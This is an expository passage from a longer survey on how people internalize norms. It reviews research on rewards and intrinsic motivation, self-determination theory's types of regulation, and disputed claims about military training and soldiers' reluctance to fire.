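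Both teams used largely the same experiments, so their results differed mostly because they sorted the experiments differently. Cameron and Pierce had averaged interesting tasks together with dull ones. Nobody claims that a reward can destroy an interest that doesn't exist, so the dull tasks diluted the result. To use invented numbers, if a reward lowers interest by 0.4 in three experiments with enjoyable puzzles and raises it by 0.2 in a fourth with a boring chore, the average is −0.25, which describes neither kind of task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan left the dull tasks out of their main analysis. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had set aside nearly a fifth of the studies for having extreme results, had used some unsuitable comparison groups, and had misclassified some experiments.

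In a 2001 reply, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce analyzed 145 experiments, separating dull tasks from interesting ones. On dull tasks, rewarded people later chose to do more than unrewarded people, by about 0.28 standard deviations. On interesting tasks, praise increased interest, while tangible rewards reduced it if people expected them and could get them without doing especially well. When the reward depended on how well people did, their interest rose or stayed the same.

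The two teams still differed most on that last claim, which depends on what happens to people who do badly. If an experimenter offers up to five dollars for good work and a student gets two, he also learns that his work was mediocre. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found a very large loss of interest, 0.88 standard deviations, in experiments where people received less than the full reward, and a much smaller loss where everyone received all of it. They counted both as effects of rewarding performance, because in schools and offices most people don't win the top prize. Cameron and her colleagues sorted the experiments more finely, according to what exactly people had to achieve. A psychologist who wants to know what payment does by itself should separate it from the bad news, but a head teacher considering a prize for the best essay has to think about the pupils who won't win it.

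By 2001, the two teams agreed that promising people a tangible reward just for doing something they already enjoy tends to reduce how much of it they do later. They disagreed about how often anyone offers such rewards outside a laboratory. A typical overjustification experiment gives one reward for one session of an activity that people like. Schools and clinics that reward good conduct with tokens mostly do so over weeks or months, for things the children were not already doing.

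In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) averaged the results of 142 randomized laboratory experiments, using the same categories as Deci and his colleagues. The averages were very close to those Deci's group had found.

| What people were rewarded for | Later free-choice time, 1999 | Later free-choice time, 2023 | Later reported interest, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
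| Praise or positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| Reward they did not expect | +0.01 | −0.04 | No reliable effect |
| Reward not tied to the task | −0.14 | +0.10 | No reliable effect |
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.36 | −0.48 | No reliable effect |
| Reward for doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Those for free-choice time in the second and third rows are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. An effect of −0.4 is moderate. It means that about two thirds of unrewarded people would spend more time on the activity than the average rewarded person, though the two groups would overlap a lot.

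The averages for surprise rewards support Lepper's original comparison better than the 1995 meta-analysis did. But Lehtivuori included only experiments published in journals, so the true figures may be smaller. Somewhat reassuringly, Deci, Koestner and Ryan found a similar loss even though they included unpublished dissertations.

After a reward for doing well, people spend less of their free time on the activity but say they find it slightly more interesting. Perhaps earning the reward makes them feel competent, and so like the task more, without making them want to do it unrewarded. Ayabe's distinction between liking and wanting would also explain this. Researchers will therefore find rewards fairly harmless if they ask people how interested they are, but find some harm if they observe what people do, which is another reason the two sides could argue for so long.

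Many economists and managers care more about how well people work while they are being paid. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 samples from forty years of research and found that people with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when pay depended directly on performance, and it predicted the quality of work better than the quantity. These results show that the two kinds of motive can operate together, but not how much intrinsic motivation remains after the incentive ends.

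The loss of interest is also hard to find in workplaces. In 42 samples of employees, Lehtivuori found almost no correlation (0.05) between performance-based pay and how interesting people found their jobs, though the results were very mixed. Where employees felt that the pay was meant to control them, the correlation was −0.10. These figures have little bearing on Deci's claim, because the employees were not randomly assigned to their jobs and most were still being paid when they answered.

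### Dull tasks, and duties

This research concerns interest and enjoyment, but norms often require things that few people enjoy, such as queuing, paying taxes and returning a lost wallet. The experiments on dull tasks are therefore more relevant to how people come to follow norms, and their results are also the most favorable to rewards.

In a 1979 experiment, Kathryn Loveland and J. Gregory Olley promised a reward for drawing to some preschoolers who liked to draw and some who didn't. A week later, the children who liked drawing drew less than similar children who had been promised nothing, while those who didn't like it drew more than similar children without the promise. They may have discovered during the rewarded session that drawing was better than they thought. After seven weeks, both differences had gone.

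The two meta-analytic teams read the evidence on dull tasks differently. Deci, Koestner and Ryan also found that rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks, by 0.18 standard deviations, but this estimate came from only a few experiments and could easily be due to chance. It would be surprising if rewards reduced this time much, because someone who would never do a boring task unpaid already spends no time on it.

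In a recent review, *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama try to reconcile the two sides. They suggest that a reward can get people started on something that doesn't yet interest them. A student with no interest in Roman history may start a video game about it for the badges. As he learns about the Romans, he notices what he still doesn't know, begins to see why the subject matters, and gets better at following it. Each of these makes further learning more rewarding, so he may carry on without badges. They think further prizes could get in the way once this has begun. This would explain why rewards help people who are not yet interested and harm those who are.

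Bardach and Murayama present this as a proposal and call for more research on whether such changes happen. It is also a theory about learning, and many duties offer little to learn. A man who returns his tenth wallet knows nothing he didn't know after the first. But the theory could apply to duties that bring people into contact with those they help. A teenager who starts visiting an old neighbor because her parents pay her may come to like him or see how lonely he is, and then she has a reason to visit even without the money.

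These findings do not show whether people internalize norms. The free-choice measure shows only that a person continues without a reward, not why, and the puzzle and drawing experiments were designed to study enjoyment. A reward might weaken a person's belief that something is a duty without reducing their enjoyment of it. To test this, researchers have to reward people for following a norm.

### Rewarding children for helping and sharing

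Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello did something close to this in 2008 with 20-month-old children. An adult dropped things and tried but failed to reach them, and the children could pick them up for her. At first, some of those who helped got a toy, some got praise and some got no response. Once the toys stopped, the children who had received them helped less often than the others. Children this young can't be performing a duty in the full sense, but few people would call handing back a dropped pen a game like drawing.

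Sharing is a stricter test because the child has to give something up. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) tested 48 children at German day-care centers. Each child played with a bee puppet operated by an experimenter. They had to pull a rope together to release four marbles, which both wanted to feed to a "marble monster". The researchers rigged the machine to give the child three marbles and the puppet one.

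In the first three rounds, the puppet pointed out that it had got only one marble. It then offered a third of the children a small gift, such as a balloon or an eraser, in exchange for another marble. It asked the rest for a marble more and more directly, and either thanked them warmly for sharing or made no comment. The researchers then stopped all gifts and praise and gave the children more chances to share. The children played three more rounds with the rope, then three in which an adult handed out dice unequally, and finally one in which the child alone received six stickers and could give some away.

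Children who had been given gifts shared less in all three situations, and none of them shared in the rounds with dice. Five of the 16 kept every sticker, compared with one of the 16 who had been praised and none of those who had heard no comment. The drop in sharing therefore carried over to situations in which nobody had given the children gifts for sharing, which makes it more relevant to norms than a drop confined to marbles.

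But the puppet had given out the gifts and then announced there would be no more, although the children could see the box was still full. They might have been punishing it for being stingy. Ulber and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 48 more children, in which an adult gave out the gifts and praise, and the puppet only received marbles.

The results were weaker. With marbles, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. With dice, the difference was clear again. With stickers, the groups gave away about the same number, although children who had been given gifts waited for more pleading first. So spite may explain part of the first result, but probably not all of it.

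Neither study rules out another explanation. In pilot tests, Ulber and colleagues noticed that children who weren't sure whether a gift was coming simply waited. In the first study, they therefore had the puppet say that the gifts were over. In the second, nobody told the children this, and each round with marbles or dice ended after 20 seconds. A child who kept her marble may have wanted to share as much as ever but been waiting for an eraser, which would be sensible if she had just learned that marbles could be exchanged for gifts. If so, the drop in sharing might disappear once she was sure the gifts were over, but each session lasted only about 25 minutes, too short to show whether it would.

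The researchers also tested only children who were willing to share from the start, leaving out nine who refused in the first rounds. Societies need norms most for people like those nine, who may also be the ones a reward would help. Ulber and colleagues say that rewards may be necessary for children who are very shy or have little interest in the activity.

They conclude that three-year-olds have an intrinsic motive to share fairly, because a reward could not have undermined a motive the children didn't have. They leave open whether children are born with it or have already internalized it from their parents. If it is internalized, the result counts against the view that internalization is permanent, since three erasers and balloons were enough to undermine the motive.

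Praise did not reduce sharing in either study, and it did not clearly increase it. With marbles, though, the children already shared most of the time, which left little room for an increase. In the 1999 meta-analysis, praise raised later interest by 0.43 standard deviations in college students but by only 0.11 in children, an effect not reliably different from zero. The teacher's praise probably did not harm the boy who handed in a glove, and it may not have influenced him much.

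The effect of praise may depend on what the adult praises. In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler reported on children aged five to eight who gave some of their winnings from a game to poor children. Children whom an adult praised, either for giving or for being helpful people, later gave more than those who were told nothing. Among the eight-year-olds, praise for being helpful people also increased other kinds of helping more than praise for giving did, as Bem's theory would predict.

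A child's experience of rewards at home may also matter. In 1989, Richard Fabes and colleagues offered some elementary school children a reward for a task that would help sick children in a hospital, and later gave them a chance to help again without one. The reward reduced later helping mainly among children whose mothers favored rewards. Perhaps these children had learned to treat a reward as the reason for doing something, and so saw less reason to help without one. But Bell's objection applies here too, since mothers may favor rewards because their children seldom help without them.

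## Self-determination theory and the degrees of internalization, 1985 to now

Deci's early experiments used puzzles, which many people enjoy. Schools, employers and governments often need people to do duller things, so someone has to prompt them at first. In the 1980s, Deci and his colleague Richard Ryan began to study how people come to do such things willingly. They argued that someone can do a dull job for its result and still feel that the decision is their own, whereas many psychologists then assumed that anyone who acts for an outside result is controlled by it. Deci and Ryan presented self-determination theory in a 1985 book and extended it over the following decades.

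In self-determination theory, people internalize norms by degrees. Someone who returns a wallet to avoid feeling guilty has internalized the norm further than someone who returns it for fear of a hidden camera, but not as far as someone who returns it because they think the owner should have the money back.

### Four reasons to recycle

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, distinguish four types of regulation, or kinds of reason for doing something that isn't enjoyable in itself. Suppose a town fines households that throw glass jars in with the rubbish, and everyone starts rinsing and recycling their jars. Ten years later, the council abolishes the fines.

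Under external regulation, a person recycles only to avoid a fine. Deci and Ryan expect this kind of compliance to fade once the penalty is removed, and not to carry over to other situations. He would stop recycling if his town dropped the fine, and he wouldn't recycle on holiday in a town without one.

Under introjected regulation, a person rewards and punishes herself. She feels guilty if she throws a jar away and proud if she recycles it, but she has never really accepted recycling as her own aim. The therapist Fritz Perls compared this to swallowing rules without digesting them. She keeps recycling after the fines end, because the council never controlled her guilt. But Deci and Ryan consider this motive fairly unstable. She may stop if she sees her neighbors' jars in the rubbish and feels less guilty.

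Under identified regulation, a person accepts the norm's purpose. He thinks it's wrong to waste glass, so he keeps recycling after the fines end and does it on holiday too. If he learned that the town was burying the glass in a landfill, he would have no reason to go on, but the woman who recycles out of guilt might keep rinsing her jars.

Under integrated regulation, a person has also reconciled the norm with his other values. Someone can sincerely believe in recycling without connecting it to how much he buys. A person who has made that connection would also have a view on whether to drive ten miles to recycle one jar. When the fines end, he would behave like someone who merely accepts the purpose of recycling, except when recycling conflicted with something else they cared about.

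None of these four people enjoys rinsing jars, so none is intrinsically motivated in Deci and Ryan's sense. Deci and Ryan still group identified and integrated regulation with intrinsic motivation as "autonomous" motivation, and call external and introjected regulation "controlled".

Some evidence suggests that guilt and conviction lead to different behavior. In 1996, Richard Koestner and colleagues reported that people who followed politics because they thought it important were more likely to vote. Those who followed it out of guilt or obligation were easier to persuade and had more mixed feelings about the result. In 1997, Isabelle Green-Demers, Luc Pelletier and Stéphane Ménard found that autonomous motives were more closely linked to environmental habits when the habits were harder to keep up. Outside pressure may get people to use a recycling bin, but not to do much more. However, participants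 in the second study reported their own habits, and people who believe in a cause may exaggerate what they do for it.

### What the three needs contribute

Deci and Ryan argue that people naturally tend to adopt the norms of those around them, but that how fully they do so depends on whether three psychological needs are met. They think these needs are innate and compare them to a plant's need for water.

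Relatedness, the need to feel connected to other people, gives a child a reason to care about her parents' rules. Competence is the need to feel effective, and to internalize a rule she has to understand its point and be able to follow it. Autonomy is the need to feel that her actions are her own. She has to be free to think about the rule, and perhaps change it, before she can fully accept it.

If parents meet a child's needs for relatedness and competence but not autonomy, Deci and Ryan expect the child to develop introjected regulation. For example, a girl may love her parents and know which bin is for glass, but if they call her a disgrace whenever she forgets to recycle, she will probably do it to avoid feeling ashamed.

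A person can be autonomous in this sense while depending on others, as when a patient willingly leaves a decision to her doctor. Parents and teachers can also support autonomy without letting children do as they like. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, contrast situations that promote choice with situations that press people toward a particular outcome. They recommend autonomy support, which means giving reasons, acknowledging feelings and leaving room for choice instead of applying pressure.

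In 1984, Koestner, Ryan and colleagues tested whether adults could set rules in this way. They had first- and second-graders paint pictures and keep the paints and the room tidy. The adult told some children only the rules. With others, she also acknowledged that slopping paint around can be fun and explained that other children would need the materials. The rules reduced interest in painting when the adult imposed them with pressure, but not when she acknowledged the children's feelings. The researchers measured whether the children still liked painting, but not whether they came to value tidiness.

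Studies of families and schools fit the theory too. In 1989, Wendy Grolnick and Ryan interviewed parents of elementary school children and found that children whose parents considered their point of view and offered choices had internalized their schoolwork further and got better results. *Pathways to Student Motivation*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bureau, Howard and colleagues, found that teachers' autonomy support predicted students' autonomous motivation more strongly than parents' did. But students' motivation may also affect how teachers treat them, since a teacher can easily offer choices to pupils who already work willingly and may put more pressure on those who don't.

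### Watching for dots of light

*Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) tested whether autonomy support causes internalization. This required a task that nobody would do for fun, so participants searched a computer screen for random dots of light and pressed a key each time they saw one.

The researchers varied three kinds of support. They gave some participants a meaningful reason for doing the task, acknowledged to some that the task might not be interesting, and used language that emphasized choice with some and more pressuring language with others. A participant could receive all three kinds of support, one or two, or none.

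After the session, each participant had some time to continue watching for dots or do something else. Deci's puzzle experiments used the same free-choice measure, but people who continued with a puzzle probably enjoyed it, whereas enjoyment is a less likely reason to keep watching for dots. Participants then answered questions about how much they valued and enjoyed the task, and how free they had felt while doing it.

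Each of the three supports increased the time people later spent on the task and how much they said they valued and enjoyed it. Some people carried on even with little or no support, so the researchers checked whether those who spent more time on the task also felt better about it.

Among people who had received two or three supports, those who carried on longer tended to value and enjoy the task more and to feel freer. Among people who had received one support or none, those who carried on longer tended to enjoy the task less and to feel less free. Deci and his co-authors concluded that the supported participants had accepted the task as worthwhile, while the others had only introjected it and were pushing themselves to continue.

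This result is valuable because it distinguishes two groups whose behavior looks the same. However, the researchers inferred introjection from the reversed correlations, which could have another cause. A participant who had heard pressuring language may have thought the experimenter still wanted her to continue, and done so reluctantly to please him, which would be compliance rather than introjection. The free period also came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would still have seen the point of the task a month later.

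In 2004, Mireille Joussemet and colleagues used a similarly dull task to compare autonomy support with rewards in children. Autonomy support had some benefits, while rewards had none. As in the 1994 experiment, children's behavior also matched their feelings more closely when they received autonomy support.

### Giving reasons and offering choices

The three supports often come together in practice, but other researchers have studied them separately. In 2008, Hyungshim Jang gave 136 college students a short, uninteresting lesson and told some of them why it was worth learning. Those students identified more with the lesson's purpose, put in more effort and understood the material better than the others. In 2017, Rachel Steingut, Erika Patall and Scott Trimble combined 23 experiments on giving a rationale and found that it tended to make people value a task more. This result is encouraging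 but weaker than it sounds, because some people who are told by an experimenter that a task is useful will repeat that when asked.

Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, a review of 60 meta-analyses, argue that a deadline or rule feels less controlling if it comes with an explanation or some sympathy. Hoffman's induction is one way of giving an explanation, but he thought it worked through guilt, whereas Deci and Ryan think an explanation lets the child see the point of the rule.

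Researchers have tested choice more thoroughly. Ryan and his co-authors describe a 2008 meta-analysis of 41 studies, in which Patall and colleagues found that people who had a choice were later more intrinsically motivated. The correlation was 0.15, equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. This is similar in size to the loss of interest that Deci, Koestner and Ryan found after tangible rewards. The effect on learning was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.05.

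The choices that helped most, such as the color of the pen, made no difference to the task. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these choices make people feel more autonomous, but acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why they should work better than others. The finding is also a problem for using choice to teach a norm, because a boy who picks the color of the recycling bin may use it more cheerfully without learning why he should recycle.

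### Whether the types really form a line

Researchers usually identify a person's type of regulation by asking why he does something. In 1989, Ryan and James Connell published a questionnaire on children's reasons for doing schoolwork, which became the model for most later ones. It has no questions about integrated regulation, because they thought children that young would seldom have reached it. They also asked children about their reasons for moral conduct, such as keeping promises to friends.

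Children with strong introjected reasons for doing schoolwork and children with strong identified reasons both reported trying hard, and their parents considered them motivated. But introjected reasons were associated with anxiety and coping badly after failure, while identified reasons were associated with enjoying school and coping well.

If the types form a line from most controlled to most autonomous, neighboring types should correlate most strongly. A child who works to avoid punishment should often also work to avoid guilt, but less often out of interest. *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (Howard, Gagné and Bureau, 2017) checked this in 486 samples. More than 205,000 people had filled in one of 13 questionnaires about why they worked, studied, exercised or played sport. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

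| | Introjected | Identified | Integrated | Intrinsic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Introjected | | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Identified | | | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Integrated | | | | 0.82 |

In the top row, the correlations fall steadily from left to right, as the theory predicts. The order was broadly the same across work, sport and school, and across the countries with enough data to compare.

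Integrated regulation is the exception, because its correlation with identified regulation was 0.91. People who say that an activity is important to them nearly always say that it is part of who they are. Integrated regulation should also be the closest of the four types to intrinsic motivation, but identified regulation was slightly closer. Howard and colleagues conclude that psychologists should either drop integrated regulation from the theory or find a better way to measure it. A questionnaire could easily miss the difference, because the two recyclers who believe in recycling would behave differently only when their values conflicted, and few questions cover such conflicts.

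Introjected regulation was as close to identified regulation as to external regulation, so it is doubtful whether researchers should group it with external regulation as "controlled". Howard and colleagues point out that introjection covers both pride and shame, which may have different effects.

Many studies reduce all the answers to one score, the relative autonomy index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

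Suppose a student's score is calculated by multiplying her ratings of intrinsic, identified, introjected and external reasons by 2, 1, −1 and −2, then adding the results. If she rates every kind of reason 3 out of 5, her score is 6 + 3 − 3 − 6, or 0. Another student rates intrinsic and external reasons 1, and identified and introjected reasons 5. His score is 2 + 5 − 5 − 2, which is also 0, although he believes strongly in his work and feels very guilty when he neglects it, while she has no strong feelings about hers. Howard and colleagues found no evidence for these weights.

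The distances between the types also varied greatly from sample to sample, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the variation. In nine samples that used one academic questionnaire, external and identified reasons correlated at 0.94. That questionnaire counts wanting a good salary later as an external reason, but a student can easily think a good salary is important.

An earlier study by Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné, who also worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, used a stricter statistical method and found no single continuum. Howard and colleagues think that method may have been too strict, because it fits badly if the motives differ in more than one way. The meta-analysis's support for a continuum also has another possible explanation. The reasons on these questionnaires range from unpleasant to pleasant, so someone who generally likes school may agree with the pleasant reasons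 and reject the unpleasant ones. That would produce much the same order even if the motives did not differ in how far people have internalized them.

### Which motives last, and which hurt

In *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (2021), Joshua Howard and colleagues combined 344 samples totaling 223,209 students to examine how different motives relate to student outcomes. Identified regulation, which means studying because one thinks it is important, was especially closely related to persistence, while intrinsic motivation was related to both success and well-being. So students who value their studies tend to keep going, even though enjoyment is a more autonomous motive. This supports the idea that people can keep up a duty they don't enjoy.

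Introjected regulation was also associated with persistence, but with signs of distress too. Guilt can evidently keep people working, though it may make them miserable. Students who worked for rewards or to avoid punishment didn't persist more or perform better than others, and their well-being was lower.

These findings match the theory's predictions fairly well, but they don't show what happens when sanctions stop. Most students still face grades, pressure from parents and the prospect of unemployment. A student who says he studies because it matters to him may also be studying because he has an exam on Monday.

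A few studies have followed people for longer. Deci and colleagues (1996) describe medical students who took a five-month course on interviewing patients, which taught them to consider patients' social and psychological problems as well as their biology. Students whose reasons for learning this became more autonomous also came to value the approach more, and the change was still evident two years later. Five months after the course, students with more autonomous reasons paid more attention to a simulated patient's point of view during an interview.

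This evidence comes much closer to meeting the tests for internalization, because the course was over and the researchers observed students' conduct as well as asking about their values. But they didn't randomly assign students to become more autonomous. Students who already wanted to talk with patients may have taken to the course more easily and would have interviewed them well anyway.

### Results of trials

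In randomized trials, researchers can change how teachers or doctors behave and see whether motives change too. People can learn autonomy support fairly quickly. In 2011, Yu-Lan Su and Johnmarshall Reeve combined 19 evaluations of training programs, mostly for people such as teachers and managers, and found that the training made them more supportive by an average of 0.63 standard deviations.

In 2012, Sung Hyeon Cheon, Reeve and Ik Soo Moon randomly assigned 19 physical education teachers in Seoul to receive training either immediately or later. By the end of the semester, students whose teachers were trained immediately reported more autonomous motivation and were more engaged in class than the other students. With only 19 teachers, though, a few unusually good ones in one group could have made much of the difference.

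The largest body of trials concerns health. In 2021, Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues combined the results of 73 experimental studies based on the theory. The programs produced small to moderate improvements in most of the motives they targeted and in healthy behavior, and some of the improvement in behavior remained at follow-up. Behavior improved more where autonomous motivation had increased more. Changes in controlled motivation were not related to changes in behavior, so giving people a reason of their own may matter more than removing the pressure on them.

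In one of the bigger trials, published in 2006, Geoffrey Williams and colleagues assigned 1,006 adult smokers to either an intensive program based on the theory or ordinary community care. More people in the program quit, and they reported more autonomous reasons for quitting. But they also used more medication and had more help from counselors. Some of them might have quit with the same amount of help from a counselor who pressured them.

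These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, but they tend to test whole packages of supports, so they can't isolate the effect of each one. Most also concern behavior that benefits the person himself, such as exercising or quitting smoking. A smoker can come to value quitting out of self-interest, which is probably easier than coming to care about a stranger's property.

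### Objections and replies

Much of the evidence depends on people knowing their own reasons and reporting them honestly. If Bem was right, people often infer their reasons from their behavior. A student who has stayed at college for three years may conclude that it must be important to her, so her persistence would explain her answer rather than the reverse. People may also say they recycle for the planet because that sounds better than admitting they fear fines.

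The theorists can answer part of this. In a 1992 study, Robert Vallerand and Robert Bissonnette asked junior college students for their reasons at the start of the year. Those who later dropped out had given less autonomous reasons. The students couldn't have inferred their reasons from staying on, because they hadn't yet done so. Experiments such as the one with the dots also measured behavior. Ryan and colleagues accept that some correlations may be larger because the same people answer both sets of questions, or because the questions overlap.

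Other critics doubt that everyone needs autonomy. Deci and Ryan claim that people can't develop in a fully healthy way if any of the three needs is neglected, even if they don't consciously value it. In 1999, Sheena Iyengar and Lepper gave children word puzzles supposedly chosen by the child, the experimenter or the child's mother. White American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves, and Asian American children when they believed their mothers had chosen.

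Defenders of the theory reply that people can act autonomously even when someone else makes the choice. A girl who trusts her mother may willingly adopt her mother's choice as her own, just as a patient may leave a decision to her doctor. In 2003, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. In all four countries, students who followed them for more autonomous reasons reported greater well-being, including when the practices emphasized the group over the individual.

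This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a child counts as autonomous both when she makes her own choice and when she happily accepts her mother's, the theory can fit almost any result unless researchers measure autonomy separately. Chirkov and his colleagues did measure it separately, but only by asking people about it.

A similar problem arises with competence. According to Ryan and his co-authors, a 2019 meta-analysis by Carlton Fong and colleagues found that negative feedback reduced intrinsic motivation compared with praise, as expected, but was no worse on average than neutral feedback or none. Ryan and his co-authors suggest that people may take silence either as neglect or as a sign of trust. That is plausible, but it could explain either lower or higher motivation after silence.

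There is also little evidence that people pass through the types in order. A child might start recycling for fear of punishment, then do it out of guilt, and finally come to believe in it. To show this, researchers would need to follow the same people as their reasons changed. In 1987, Cristine Chandler and Connell found that older children gave more internalized reasons than younger ones for doing things adults had originally made them do. This fits the sequence, but the children might have skipped the guilt stage. Motives can also weaken with age. In a 2005 study, Nancy Otis, Frederick Grouzet and Pelletier followed students from eighth to tenth grade and found that their intrinsic and extrinsic motives for schoolwork both weakened.

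Ryan and Deci replied in 2000 that the continuum is not a series of developmental stages. A person can adopt a norm at any point along it and move in either direction. Someone new to the town might believe in recycling from the first day, then lose sight of the reason after years of fines.

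## Whether military training overrides the prohibition on killing, 1995 to now

Children learn early that they must not hurt people, and most adults never seriously consider killing anyone. In wartime, governments award some of these adults medals for killing that would otherwise be a crime. If a few months of military training can undo a norm that people have kept since childhood, even a well internalized norm is easier to lose than most theories of conscience imply.

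Dave Grossman, a US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that military training can override the resistance to killing. In his account, most people resist killing so strongly that few American riflemen fired at the enemy in the Second World War, even when their own lives were in danger. The Army then changed its training, and by the Vietnam War nearly all riflemen fired. Grossman thought many of them later suffered lasting distress as a result.

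### Marshall's figures

The figures go back to S. L. A. Marshall, a newspaperman who worked as an Army historian during the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he introduced the "ratio of fire", the share of soldiers in contact with the enemy who fire their weapons. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* quotes his claim that, on average, no more than 15% of the men fired at all during an engagement. In the most aggressive companies, he wrote, about one man in four did.

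Marshall thought soldiers might not fire because fear makes men freeze and because a minority does most of the work in any group. He also thought people absorb civilization's fear of aggression so deeply that it keeps a soldier from firing without his noticing. Peace Magazine's review of Grossman's *On Killing* quotes Marshall's remark that at the vital point the soldier "becomes a conscientious objector".

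Only the fear of aggression involves a norm, and Grossman adopted this explanation. He also thought the resistance to killing had biological roots. In *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, an essay from shortly before the book, he points out that rattlesnakes wrestle each other instead of biting. Other animals are less restrained. Between 1974 and 1977, Jane Goodall's team in Tanzania recorded one group of chimpanzees killing off another. An inborn aversion to killing would not be an internalized norm, though parents could build on it when they teach a child not to hit.

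| War | Share who fired, according to Grossman's essay | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War | 15–20% | Marshall |
| Korea | 55% | Marshall |
| Vietnam | 80–95% | A military historian's figure (80%) and a survey of veterans (95%) |

### How practice on a range might change what soldiers do

American recruits in the Second World War fired a series of shots at a bull's-eye and then found out where they had hit. On later ranges, Grossman explains, a soldier in full combat gear stands in a foxhole while man-shaped targets pop up in front of him. He has to shoot at once, and a target falls if he hits it. Hits count toward a badge, which may bring praise or a three-day pass.

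Grossman calls this training operant conditioning, the way a rat learns to press a lever for food. The human shape is the cue, shooting is the response, and the falling target and the badge are the rewards. After hundreds of repetitions, a soldier in combat should shoot at a human shape before he has thought about whether he wants to. According to EJMAS's review of *On Killing*, the book names two further methods. They are desensitization, such as having recruits chant about killing, and denial, in which a soldier has rehearsed the act so often that he can half believe he is shooting at another practice target.

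In Grossman's account, a soldier can be trained to kill without changing his mind about killing. Mowrer described conditioned fear that stops a boy as he reaches for a toy, but Grossman's soldier is conditioned to fire before fear or guilt can stop him. If Grossman is right, the soldier might still hold his old norm against killing when he gets home.

Grossman also names authority, the group, distance and dehumanization as influences. Marshall reported that nearly all the men in some units fired while a leader watched and encouraged them, and that the rate fell to 15 to 20% when he left. In a group, soldiers don't want to let their comrades down, and they can share the responsibility for a death, which may be why crews nearly always fire their machine guns. Distance also makes killing easier. Grossman notes that bomber and artillery crews very rarely refuse to fire, and that executioners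 traditionally hood or blindfold the condemned person. Soldiers who dehumanize the enemy, regarding them as a lesser kind of being, have less reluctance to overcome.

Laboratory evidence supports the claims about authority and distance better than any battlefield evidence does. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order people to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks. About 65% continued to the highest level when the victim was in another room. The figure was 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate, and about 21% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. But the experimenter assured them that the shocks would do no permanent damage, so most were not knowingly agreeing to kill anyone. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reviewed Milgram's records and found that participants who fully believed the shocks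 were real were less likely to obey.

Marshall's story about the leaders resembles the test of removing the observer. If men fired only when a leader was watching, they fired to comply and didn't fire when left to themselves. That would be strong evidence of how deeply people internalize the norm against killing, but only if Marshall really had counted who fired.

### Whether Marshall counted anyone

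Marshall said his figures came from group interviews, in which he gathered a company soon after a fight and had the men reconstruct it together. In 1988, the military historian Roger Spiller published an attempt to trace the figures. As American Heritage recounts, Marshall wrote in 1947 that he had interviewed about 400 companies, but later gave the number as 603, and later still as more than 500. He said it took two to four days to question one company about one day of fighting. Spiller calculated that 400 such interviews would have taken Marshall until the autumn of 1946, well after the war.

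John Westover, Marshall's assistant in Europe, sat in on most of the interviews and could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Spiller found no sign of statistics on who had fired in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks, and concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Marshall had carefully investigated one battle, on the Pacific island of Makin in 1943. The Army's published account, largely his own work, includes a complaint about "trigger-happy" men. At one point, a soldier shouted that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and the men around him fired at bushes until the place seemed ablaze. He then admitted he had seen nobody.

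Spiller's evidence concerns the Second World War, but a witness from Korea described much the same methods. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to the front in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall interviewing about half a dozen tired soldiers in a bunker. Marshall asked open questions such as "What did you see?" and occasionally made a note on a steno pad. Whether men had fired came up only incidentally. When Brennan asked about the percentages in his book, Marshall said they were supportable, but Brennan wasn't sure he ever got a definite answer about how Marshall arrived at them. Chambers thinks the famous figure was "probably a guess". Brennan saw only two or three of these sessions, years after the book came out, and was recalling them almost half a century later, so his testimony would not prove much on its own,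 but it agrees with Spiller's evidence.

Marshall also has defenders. In a letter to American Heritage, a wartime colleague, apparently Westover himself, insisted that he and Marshall had discussed the ratio of men who fired. He said their interviews had confirmed his own impression, from Africa and Italy, that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive. But he called the statistics Marshall's, and an impression that many soldiers hold back does not establish a figure of 15%. Another correspondent, in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, listed some of Marshall's other unorthodox opinions, such as that soldiers went into combat overloaded, and asked whether he had made up all of those too. Marshall may well have been right about the loads, but that doesn't support his ratio of fire.

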